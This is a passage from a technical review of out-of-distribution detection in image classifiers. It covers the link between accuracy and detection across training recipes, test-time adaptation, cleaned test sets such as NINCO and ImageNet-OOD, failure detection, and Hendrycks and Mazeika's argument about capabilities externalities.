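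The label-noise study also contains some contrary evidence. In a further test, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on half of the classes in a bird or aircraft dataset, with the other half as unknowns. Adding uniform noise to the training labels pushed AUROC on misclassified images towards 50%, so detection on those images did get worse with noisier labels in this test.

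The results on correctly classified images also suggest that the number of errors is only part of the explanation. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the strong correlation in the label-noise study came almost entirely from detection on these images. If so, the more accurate classifiers were also better at separating the images they got right from the unknown ones. The formula's weights can't produce that improvement. The Oxford group's explanation, which is based on the size of the features, fits it better.

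The share of the link with accuracy that comes from fewer errors therefore depends on the detector and the dataset. It could be more than half for MSP on a difficult dataset, but it is almost none for GRAM, judging by the ImageNet averages. Krumpl and colleagues found the widest gaps between the two parts in detectors that rely only on the classifier's output, so a reduction in errors should matter most for those detectors.

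### When rejecting a misclassified image is useful

A detector's AUROC falls when it gives a misclassified image of a horse a lower score than an image of a teapot. Whether the lower score is a fault depends on what happens to the images the detector rejects. If a person checks them, the horse labelled "cat" should be among them, because the classifier is wrong about both the horse and the teapot. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask at the end of their paper whether detectors should be expected to accept misclassified images.

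A user who wants to catch every kind of failure could instead compare the correctly labelled images with all the others. In the six-image example, the correct images score 0.95 and 0.80, and the images to reject score 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The correct image scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons, so the AUROC is 87.5% instead of 77.8%, even though the detector is the same.

This can also change which detector is best. The last column below shows the AUROC if half of the images to reject are unknown and half are misclassified, calculated by averaging the two corresponding AUROCs from Krumpl and colleagues.

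| Detector | All known against unknown, at 76.19% accuracy | Correct against unknown or misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.9 | 76.1 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 69.9 |

GRAM is the best of the three methods at the usual task but the worst at catching failures in general, because it is no better than chance at finding misclassified images. MSP is the best at catching failures and would still be with any other mix of misclassified and unknown images, because it has the highest average on each kind, although its lead on unknown images is only about a point.

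For other users, confusing misclassified images with out-of-distribution ones is a serious problem. A biologist looking for undiscovered moths wants to see new species, not poor photographs of common ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 photographs show a new species and the classifier is 76% accurate on the other 990. It will mislabel about 238 of them, or 24 for every photograph of a new species. If the detector can't tell these errors from the new species, nearly everything it flags will be a moth of a species the classifier was trained on. A more accurate classifier would shorten the list of flagged photographs, but a detector that separates errors from new species would help even if accuracy stayed the same.

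## One network trained in 56 ways

The separate scores for correct and misclassified ImageNet images came from a larger experiment. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same images by different methods. Average detection improved as accuracy rose to the standard network's level, then worsened as accuracy rose further.

### Holding the architecture and the data fixed

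The 525 classifiers in Galil's study differ in architecture, size and pretraining, and any of these differences could produce a correlation between accuracy and detection performance. A larger network may do better at both tasks. Architectures also differ in their typical feature values, so a detector may work better on some than on others. Extra pretraining can raise accuracy while also exposing a network to the classes that are supposed to be unknown. Krumpl and colleagues removed all three possibilities by using only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with no other data.

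The networks were ready-made, and none was tuned for out-of-distribution detection. The table groups them by training method and gives each group's range of accuracy and average AUROC (%).

| Group | Networks | Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | the original ResNet-50 recipe | 76.2 | 89.1 |
| Adversarial | 15 | images altered to mislead the network | 54.6–75.9 | 70.6–88.9 |
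| Augmentation | 22 | distorted, restyled or blended images | 60.2–78.6 | 79.7–89.7 |
| Contrastive or self-supervised | 7 | features learned by comparing images, then a classifier trained on labels | 69.0–77.4 | 79.0–88.0 |
| Modern recipes | 10 | several techniques combined to raise accuracy | 77.5–80.9 | 74.3–86.7 |
| Random filters | 1 | spatial filters frozen at random values | 74.9 | 79.8 |

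Each average covers 21 post-hoc detectors and eight test sets in four categories. The near-OOD category contains the Oxford group's Hard set and NINCO, whose images people checked by eye for known classes. The far-OOD sets are nature photographs, textures and a varied collection of web images. The "extreme" category contains handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the "synthetic" one contains artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

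Some detectors have adjustable settings, which their inventors usually chose on a standard network. The researchers retuned these settings with a validation set of known and unknown images, so outdated settings are unlikely to explain why a detector does badly on a new recipe.

The design isolates the effect of each training recipe as a whole, but the modern recipes change many things at once, so it can't separate the effects of the individual changes. The study also includes only one trained network per recipe, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

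### The rise and the fall

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 among networks with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19%, −0.082 among more accurate networks, and 0.04 across all the networks.

Detection could decline more than a correlation of −0.082 suggests, because that correlation pools separate results for each detector and kind of unknown image. Differences between the networks' average results account for only 9.7% of the variation in the pooled results, according to the study's variance analysis. Even a perfect predictor of those averages would therefore have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.31 with the pooled results.

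Krumpl and colleagues list each network's average AUROC in their supplement. Among the 27 networks with at least 76.19% accuracy, these averages tend to fall as accuracy rises (Spearman correlation −0.58). The ten modern recipes average 79.7% accuracy and 81.7% AUROC, which is 3.5 points more accuracy and 7.4 points less AUROC than the standard network.

It doesn't follow that higher accuracy causes the decline. Eight of the networks are within a third of a point of each other in accuracy, yet their average AUROCs differ by up to 10.7 points:

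| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.7 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.5 |
| RandAugment | 77.65 | 88.8 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 77.69 | 88.8 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.1 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.1 |
| A3, a modern recipe | 77.45 | 79.1 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37 | 79.0 |

AugMix and AutoAugment beat the standard network by 1.3 to 1.4 points of accuracy and about half a point of AUROC. Only some methods of raising accuracy make detection worse, but the most accurate networks in the study mostly use those methods.

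The rise also comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, which make up 15 of the 29 networks below 76.19% accuracy. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.96 among those 15, but only 0.29 among the other 14. In the pooled results, Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation within the augmentation, self-supervised or modern groups. So the rise is mostly evidence that strong adversarial training damages both accuracy and detection.

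A few pairs of networks differ only in how long they trained. For MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, training for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% and average AUROC from 84.1% to 85.6%. For PixMix, which blends training photographs with patterned images, training for 180 epochs instead of 90 raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered AUROC from 88.1% to 87.3%. These AUROC changes are so small that they could be due to chance.

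### Smaller features and overlapping logits

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to heavy regularisation, meaning techniques that stop a network from fitting its training labels too closely. They examined four networks in detail: the standard one and three trained with mixup, CutMix and the TorchVision 2 recipe, respectively. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines mixup and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging.

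The table gives the spread and average length of each network's features relative to TorchVision 2. The last two columns show the percentage of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known images. Lower is better, and random guessing would give 95%. For MLS, the unknown images are nature photographs from iNaturalist.

| Training | Accuracy | Feature variance | Feature length | Unknowns accepted, MLS | Unknowns accepted, ReAct |
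|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 4.20 | 2.91 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 1.34 | 1.40 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

With each step down the table, accuracy rises, the features shrink and both detectors get worse. The largest logits also span a narrower range, so those of known and unknown images overlap more.

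The loss function may explain why blended labels have this effect. With ordinary labels, a network that already classifies an image correctly can reduce its loss further by making its features larger. This is how the Oxford group explains the large features of known images. Mixup removes much of this benefit. Suppose a training image is a blend with the label 60% "dog" and 40% "cat". Ignoring other classes, the loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the "dog" logit is 0.41 above the "cat" logit. A gap of 3 would raise the loss to 1.25. Large features tend to produce large gaps, so training on blends discourages them. This removes much of the difference in feature size that MLS relies on.

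Results from other groups fit this explanation. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), adding mixup lowered AUROC by 3.6 points for MSP, 21.0 for ODIN and 15.3 for the energy score, a smoothed version of the largest logit. The nearest-neighbour detector, which doesn't use the logits, gained 2.5 points. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) also traces the weakness of networks trained with TorchVision recipes to their largest logits. Correcting the responsible augmentations improved detection while accuracy remained strong. This is better evidence than a comparison of four finished networks, because the researchers changed the suspected cause.

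However, blended labels can't be the whole explanation. Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images in the same class, doesn't depend on blended labels but still has one of the lowest AUROCs in the study.

The experiment also tests the Oxford group's argument that accurate classifiers detect unknown classes well because they are better calibrated. Krumpl and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Its correlation with AUROC was only −0.17, mostly because of the adversarially trained networks. Two of the modern recipes, C2 and D, have almost the same accuracy (80.0%) and average AUROC (83.4% and 83.5%), but their calibration errors are 15.9% and 3.0%. Calibration on known images therefore predicts detection poorly in this set of networks.

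### The pairing of network and detector

An average over 21 detectors hides large differences between them. The decline at high accuracy is steep for SCALE and ReAct, which modify a network's features before calculating a score. It is negligible for GRAM and for GEN, a form of entropy based on the class probabilities. KLM, which compares an image's class probabilities with those typical of each class, shows no decline.

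How well a detector works can depend on the training recipe, as with ReAct, for example. In the standard network, the last layer's features have a fairly constant average activation on known images and a lower, more variable one on unknown images. ReAct caps unusually high activations, which separates the two groups better. Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 progressively change this pattern, and capping stops helping.

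Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for heavily regularised networks, because these depend less on the size of particular activations. GRAM and the nearest-neighbour detector fit this advice, but GEN and KLM fit it less well, since they held up while using only the network's output. Detectors that work with probabilities may be protected because softmax removes some information about the overall size of the logits, but the study doesn't test this.

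The researchers also ranked the detectors on each network, from 1 (best) to 21 (worst), and averaged the ranks. SCALE came first with an average rank of 5.15, and GRAM second with 6.54. MSP was among the lower-ranked methods. SCALE came first despite its steep decline because it does so well on the networks that suit it. GRAM is more consistent, and its average score was only 1.7 points below its score on the standard network. Many detectors, including SCALE, ReAct and ASH, got their best or nearly best results on the standard network, which suggests that their inventors had tuned them to it.

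To measure how much the pairing matters, Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. An invented example shows what a pairing effect, or interaction, means:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 90 | 80 |
| Network 2 | 80 | 90 |

Both networks average 85, and so do both detectors. Knowing only the network or only the detector doesn't help predict the score, because all the variation comes from how the two are paired.

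In the real data, the category of unknown images accounted for 34% of the variation, the pairing of network and detector for 21%, the network by itself for 10%, and the detector by itself for 7%. When the near-OOD test sets, on which all the detectors perform poorly, were excluded, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

These percentages depend on what the researchers included. Digits and artificial images, for example, are much easier for some detectors than for others, and the differences between networks were often largest on those images. Near-OOD results also rose and fell with accuracy, but within a narrower range. The average decline may therefore overstate the effect for a user who mainly expects new classes of ordinary objects.

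MSP and MLS matter most for comparison with the earlier studies. MSP improved steeply as accuracy rose over the lower range of accuracies. Across the full range, however, the supplement reports consistently weak or non-significant Spearman correlations between accuracy and the performance of individual detectors, whereas Galil and colleagues found an average of 0.65 for MSP. A rank correlation can be low when performance rises and then falls, but the low values here also reflect how poorly accuracy predicts detection performance across networks trained by such different recipes.

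To check another architecture, the researchers tested four vision transformers, also trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection on average. Detectors based on distances and feature statistics again performed well, while those that reshape the features did much worse. Four networks are too few to show whether transformers follow the same rise and fall, and the result may be partly due to the detectors, which were designed for convolutional networks.

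### Why the Oxford recipe improved both measures

Vaze and colleagues had raised both accuracy and AUROC on small datasets with longer training, augmentation and label smoothing. Their results are compatible with the ImageNet decline because the training methods and starting points were different.

The Oxford recipe used RandAugment, which distorts images without blending their labels. On ImageNet, RandAugment raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the standard network and lowered average AUROC by only 0.3. The recipe didn't use mixup or CutMix, which lower AUROC much more.

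The Oxford baseline also had far more room to improve. Its accuracy on TinyImageNet rose by 18.2 points even before label smoothing, whereas TorchVision 2 adds only 4.7 points to the standard ResNet-50. At the Oxford rate of about half a point of AUROC per point of accuracy, a 4.7-point gain would raise AUROC by about 2.3 points, but average AUROC fell by 14.7 points. A drop that large could hide a modest benefit from better classification on ImageNet.

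For the same reason, 76.19% is probably not a general threshold above which higher accuracy worsens detection. It is the accuracy of one standard training recipe on ImageNet, and most of the networks above it were trained with techniques that recipe lacks. The Oxford study's nearly perfect correlation came from ResNets of different depths, whereas Krumpl and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues before them, kept the depth fixed and varied the training.

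The results for label smoothing are harder to reconcile. It raised AUROC by 4.6 points on TinyImageNet, but the ImageNet study has no network that adds only label smoothing to the standard recipe. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing consistently worsened a related ability, rejecting images that the classifier has mislabelled, across a range of large-scale tasks and architectures.

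They found that label smoothing lowers the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which makes correct and incorrect predictions harder to distinguish. Rescaling the logits after training recovered the lost performance, so the network still contained the information needed to tell the two apart. If unknown images behave like known images that the network is likely to get wrong, label smoothing should hurt their detection too. But the TinyImageNet result suggests the opposite, and it's unclear whether the dataset, the network or the task explains the difference.

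### Updating a network while it is in use

Finished networks that differ in accuracy may also differ in other ways that affect detection. Test-time adaptation tests claim (b), that raising accuracy causes detection to improve, more directly because it starts from a single trained network and changes it during use. It is designed to help the network cope with covariate shift, such as blur from a dirty camera lens, without new labels. Tent, a simple method, adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the features, so that its predictions on the incoming images become more confident.

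The difficulty is that some of those images may belong to unknown classes. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, started with a CIFAR-10 classifier and fed it batches in which half the images were from CIFAR-10 and half were house numbers. All the images had strong artificial corruption, such as noise or blur. The researchers compared Tent with methods that try to limit the influence of unknown images:

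- SoTTA updates the network only on images with high confidence.
- OSTTA skips images whose confidence drops after an update.
- SAR skips images with uncertain predictions or unstable updates.
- UniEnt raises confidence on images that it judges to be known and lowers it on the others.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7 | 77.9 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 68.1 |
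| OSTTA | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| UniEnt | 84.6 | 87.2 |

All five methods made the classifier more accurate, but three made detection worse. SoTTA produced the most accurate classifier and the lowest AUROC. UniEnt improved accuracy the least but raised AUROC by 9.3 points. This is clear evidence against the strong form of claim (b), since a single procedure made the same network more accurate but worse at detection.

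Tent probably made detection worse because it raises confidence on house numbers along with everything else. Li and Shelhamer replaced softmax with a sigmoid output, which gives each class an independent probability, so all of them can be low for an unknown image. They retrained only the last layer and matched the original accuracy on clean images. Tent then reached 85.1% accuracy, 0.2 points lower than before, and a detection AUROC of 83.0%, 13 points higher.

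The conflict was much weaker when the unknowns were CIFAR-100 images. Tent raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.2%, while AUROC fell only from 77.6% to 77.0%. Adapting to corrupted photographs of other objects may interfere less with the network than adapting to house numbers.

On a corrupted version of ImageNet, OSTTA more than doubled accuracy, from 18.2% to 38.3%, but AUROC stayed at about 43%. That result is weak evidence about the effect on detection in general, because the unknown images came from ImageNet-O, which was designed to be hard for a ResNet-50, the network used in this test. The ranking of the methods also depended on the known images. When these were cartoons, sculptures and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, SoTTA had the best AUROC, 78.0%, compared with 51.4% for Tent.

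## Cleaned test sets and what detectors respond to

Most of the ImageNet results so far come from test sets that nobody had checked image by image. Some of the "unknown" images show known classes, and others differ from the training photographs in style as well as content. Either problem can distort measurements of how well a detector recognises new classes. Two research groups built cleaner test sets and came to different conclusions about newer post-hoc detectors.

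### Known objects in the "unknown" images

For *In or Out?*, Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet test sets. Leaving out unclear cases, they counted how many showed a known class:

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Oxford Easy set | 53.4% |
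| Oxford Hard set | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied web images) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the known and unknown classes overlap. The Oxford sets include "rainbow lorikeet" as an unknown class, although "lorikeet" is a known one. Other images happen to contain a known object, such as a plate in a photograph labelled "table knife".

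Test images that are meant to be unknown but also contain a known class lower the detection scores of good classifiers. One photograph shows a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the test counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct rejection. The correlations between accuracy and detection in the Oxford and Galil studies may therefore be too low, since both used test sets heavily contaminated with such images.

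It's hard to say how much the known objects in the Oxford Easy set lower the measured AUROC. If they were as recognisable as those in ordinary test images, even a perfect detector would reach only about 73%, because it could do no better than chance on the 53.4% of images that contain them. The Oxford group's ResNet-50 reached 78.7%, so it must have given many of these images low scores, probably because the known objects were small or partly hidden.

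Contamination also made a specialised detector look worse relative to the baseline in some cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the false-acceptance rate, the share of unknown images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. When they removed the contaminated images from Species, the rate for a vision transformer fell by 25.6% with the baseline, MSP, and by 33.2% with the specialised detector, Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6% and 26.3%, respectively.

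### NINCO

The same researchers built a new test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, using a network's top five predictions to remind them of the 1,000 known classes, and dropped any image in which a known object was even partly visible. Some classes are still very hard. For example, networks confuse doughnuts with bagels and Galápagos fur seals with sea lions.

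In tests of a range of detectors on 26 classifiers, MLS had a lower AUROC than MSP on 19 classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class, had a higher AUROC than MSP on all 26, by 1.9 to 9.7 points, and a lower false-acceptance rate on 22. It achieved these gains without any change in classifier accuracy, on images that people had checked individually.

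The ranking of detectors changed too. With a pretrained vision transformer, ViM ranked first on the older test sets and relative Mahalanobis ranked sixth. On NINCO, ordinary Mahalanobis ranked first and relative Mahalanobis second. Cleaning may not be the only reason, because NINCO also contains different kinds of objects.

With MSP, the false-acceptance rate fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. But the link with accuracy depends on the measure and the detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues list results for 12 networks trained only on ImageNet, from which we can calculate Pearson correlations:

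| Detector and measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| MSP, false-acceptance rate | −0.80 |
| MSP, AUROC | 0.16 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, AUROC | 0.85 |

Twelve networks are too few for precise estimates, but the gap between the two MSP figures is large. One possible reason is that the false-acceptance rate depends on a single threshold, set by the known images with the lowest scores. With MSP, the classifier mislabels many of those images, and a more accurate classifier mislabels fewer.

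When Bitterwolf and colleagues instead chose the best detector for each network, the linear relation between accuracy and the false-acceptance rate disappeared. A pretrained BiT network with only 82.3% accuracy reached a rate of 40.7% using ViM. None of the 12 networks without extra pretraining got below 53.7%, although most were more accurate. (Pretraining had covered some of the unknown classes, but the researchers found no clear sign that it helped more on those.)

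The detectors that did well on NINCO often failed on much simpler images. The researchers made 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey images, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images in it. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With one ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. A blocked or broken camera could produce images like these, so doing better on photographs of new objects doesn't make a detector safer in every respect.

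### ImageNet-OOD

Most NINCO images come from outside ImageNet, so they may look slightly different from the known ones for reasons unrelated to their class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) tried to avoid this by drawing the unknown classes from the full ImageNet database, as the Oxford group had. Like Galil and colleagues, they removed the known classes along with any broader or narrower versions of them. They also removed all living things, because WordNet handles these inconsistently. For instance, it doesn't list "cattle" under "herbivore". They then spent 26 hours choosing and reviewing classes by eye to exclude pairs that people can't reliably tell apart, such as "violin" and "viola". This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

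They then compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On OpenImage-O, an older test set, several newer detectors clearly beat MSP. The lead in AUROC was 5.5 points for ASH, which alters a network's features before scoring, 4.3 for ViM and 3.3 for MLS. On ImageNet-OOD, MLS beat MSP by 0.7 points, ViM tied with it, and ASH was 0.3 points behind. Max-Cosine, which uses the angle between an image's features and the weights for each class, had the largest gain over MSP, at 0.9 points.

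Known objects can't explain much of this difference, since fewer than 5% of the OpenImage-O images contain any. More likely, the newer detectors were partly responding to how the OpenImage-O images look, although the two sets also contain different objects.

The results seem to contradict those on NINCO, but the two studies mostly agree where they tested similar networks. The table shows AUROC (%).

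| Detector | ImageNet-OOD, 13 convolutional networks | NINCO, ResNet-50 | NINCO, pretrained vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 81.5 | 87.2 |
| MLS | 80.5 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 81.2 | 92.7 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 81.3 | 94.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 75.8 | 95.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 76.3 | 85.9 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 64.6 | 92.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | not tested | 85.0 | 94.0 |

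In both convolutional columns, MLS, energy and ViM are within a point of MSP, while Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour and ReAct are well below it. The large gains come from the pretrained transformer and from relative Mahalanobis, neither of which Yang and colleagues tested. Their finding that newer detectors bring almost no benefit is therefore well supported for ordinary convolutional networks, but it doesn't extend to every network and detector.

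### Drawings, zooms and blur

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly detectors react to covariate shift. They used ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of known classes, as the known images and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown ones. A detector that responded only to new classes would have an AUROC well above 50%. MSP scored 48.0%, ViM 35.9% and ReAct 35.0%. Given a random drawing of a known object and a random photograph of a new one, ViM rates the drawing as less familiar 64% of the time.

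The researchers tested whether drawings were easier to flag only because they were less similar to the training photographs than the new objects were. They used a separate network, trained without ImageNet, to measure each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph. Even at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging drawings than new classes, and the difference was statistically significant.

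One photograph of an ostrich shows the effect. At first, all the detectors scored it higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When the researchers zoomed in, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and its MSP score was still higher than those of 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Its ViM score was higher than those of only 61.6%.

A further test used five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a detector applied to it should have an AUROC of about 50% on any images. The AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged strongly blurred ImageNet photographs as unknown more often than the originals, and noisy ones less often. At least some of the detectors' response to blur and noise therefore does not depend on what a network has learned about classes.

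### Whether a classifier can answer the question at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that what classifiers learn is a more basic problem than the test sets. A classifier learns to tell its known classes apart, and it can do that without learning what distinguishes them from everything else.

High accuracy on an easy set of classes is not enough for good detection. Feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, so they fail if the network never learned the features that distinguish unknown classes from known ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks. When they used dogs as the unknown class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of just 53.7%, because the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely.

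Even when useful features exist, it may be unclear which ones a detector should use. Choosing the best feature directions for each test set by looking at its unknown images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one test set made detection worse on others.

Scores based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. A photograph of objects from several known classes can make it unsure, even though nothing in the picture is new. When Li and colleagues restricted the known images to such photographs, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. A classifier can also be confident about an object from a class it wasn't trained on. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

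Larger models and more data reduced these problems without removing them. With MSP, the false-acceptance rate on ImageNet-OOD was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet images. With MLS, the rates were 80.4% and 44.8%. A simple linear classifier trained on the large transformer's features, using examples of both known and unknown images, still had an AUROC more than 5 points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible.

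That is too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Training a linear classifier on the test set's own unknown images can also make detection look easier than it is. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) trained similar classifiers, which averaged an AUROC of 98.9% on ImageNet. The average fell to 91.7% when the unknown images came from a test set that the classifier hadn't trained on. Much of the apparent success had come from recognising a particular dataset. So a better general-purpose detector may be unable to close part of the gap that Li and colleagues found between their linear classifier and existing detectors.

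Their argument shows that training a classifier does not guarantee that it can detect new classes, but it is less informative about how often detection fails in practice. A network can separate three classes using very few features, but it needs many more to separate 1,000, and some of these will also distinguish new objects. Without such features, the AUROCs of over 90% on NINCO would be hard to explain.

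### Catching failures instead of new classes

One reply to Li and colleagues is that many users mainly want to catch wrong labels, and a classifier's uncertainty about its label is relevant to that even if it doesn't show whether an image belongs to a new class. *TrustLoRA* (2025) uses the term "failure detection" for the broader goal of rejecting both misclassified images and images from new classes.

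MSP is much harder to beat at failure detection. In the ImageNet-OOD study, it had the highest AUROC of the nine detectors in all five failure-detection tests. With standard ImageNet photographs as the known images and ImageNet-OOD as the new classes, MSP scored 86.9% and the next-best detector scored 84.8%. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures.

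MLS has an AUROC 0.7 points higher than MSP's for new-class detection but is 2.8 points behind MSP at failure detection. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared how the two rank the same images. Both differences arose because MLS ranked misclassified known images higher than MSP did, not because it ranked new classes lower.

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that MLS isn't really better at detecting new classes. But a new-class detector should accept a terrier whose exact breed is unclear, so ranking it above a teapot is a real improvement at that task. It is a drawback only if the goal is to catch wrong breed labels. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating the two tasks together, since a system in use will encounter both new classes and known objects that it mislabels.

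Some of Li and colleagues' objections still apply to failure detection. If a network is fully confident that a dog is a truck, MSP misses the error whether dogs are a new class or one the network was trained on.

### Newer detectors on the cleaner sets

Some recent gains over MSP on NINCO are sizeable. On a small Swin transformer, the detector in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) accepted 41.9% of NINCO images, compared with 61.2% for MSP. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal from the network's features to existing scores. On one network, the AUROC on NINCO was 81.1% for MSP, 86.5% for GEN, and 88.6% for GEN with the extra signal.

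The results for GEN are more persuasive because neither paper introduced it, and people testing their own methods may choose favourable settings. GEN clearly beat MSP in both papers, but some well-known detectors did much worse than MSP in the same experiments. On the Swin transformer, ASH accepted 94.4% of NINCO images, and in the other paper MLS had an AUROC of 76.4%. As in the comparison of 56 training recipes, a detector that works well on one network can fail on another.

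Tuning on outlier images may also produce false gains, but the effect seems minor for simple detectors. Lee and Kang found no inflation when researchers chose a single constant on a separate validation set, which is the usual practice. They also tested a score with no tuned constants, based on the distances between an image and each class, and it beat an improved version of Mahalanobis on 16 of 17 networks.

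*Fi-ImageNet-1k* is a stricter test because its unknown images come from ImageNet's own validation set, where annotators had mistakenly given them known labels. Variants of Mahalanobis were the best of 21 detectors on six of the eight supervised networks. The best detector led the runner-up by only 2.1 points of false-acceptance rate on the ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3-7B. DINOv3-7B was the strongest network, but it still accepted 64.4% of the unknown images.

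On cleaned data, the claim that a strong baseline removes the gains from specialised detectors therefore holds for several popular detectors on convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, and more widely if the goal is to catch failures. It doesn't hold for new-class detection in general, since relative Mahalanobis beat MSP on every network tested with NINCO. The size of a gain also depends heavily on the test set. ASH led by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but that lead disappeared on ImageNet-OOD with the same 13 networks.

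## The argument that detection can improve without accuracy

Relative Mahalanobis beat MSP on NINCO with no change in accuracy, so detection can improve without a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had already argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that this is possible and that safety researchers should aim for it. Their paper is a guide to judging whether research reduces the risk of catastrophes caused by AI, and its running example is anomaly detection, which includes OOD detection.

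### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making. They think greater capability has mixed effects on safety. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, but it may also do more damage if someone misuses it or people lose control of it.

When a method raises AUROC and also makes the classifier more accurate, Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra accuracy a capabilities externality. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, ideally with almost no externality. Many other people already work on capabilities, so a safety gain that comes from higher accuracy would probably have happened anyway. Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers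 already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can use other people's advances.

They advise evaluating each method on both the safety measure and something that tracks general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy. Dividing one result by the other would be misleading, although they speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio". In the study of 56 training recipes, the standard network had an average AUROC of 89.1% and an accuracy of 76.2%, a ratio of 1.17. The least accurate adversarially trained network was worse on both, at about 71% and 54.6%, but had a higher ratio of 1.30.

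The balance also depends on which safety measure we choose. Hendrycks and Mazeika think adversarial training improves the balance because it makes networks harder to mislead while lowering their ordinary accuracy. But in the same study, strong adversarial training also made detection much worse.

### A plot without named methods

For detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika's only evidence is a plot of ImageNet accuracy against anomaly-detection performance. They accept that the two are correlated across "vanilla" models, but conclude that "differential progress is possible without simply increasing accuracy". According to the caption, the plot includes a "capabilities method" that makes the model no safer than it would be by default.

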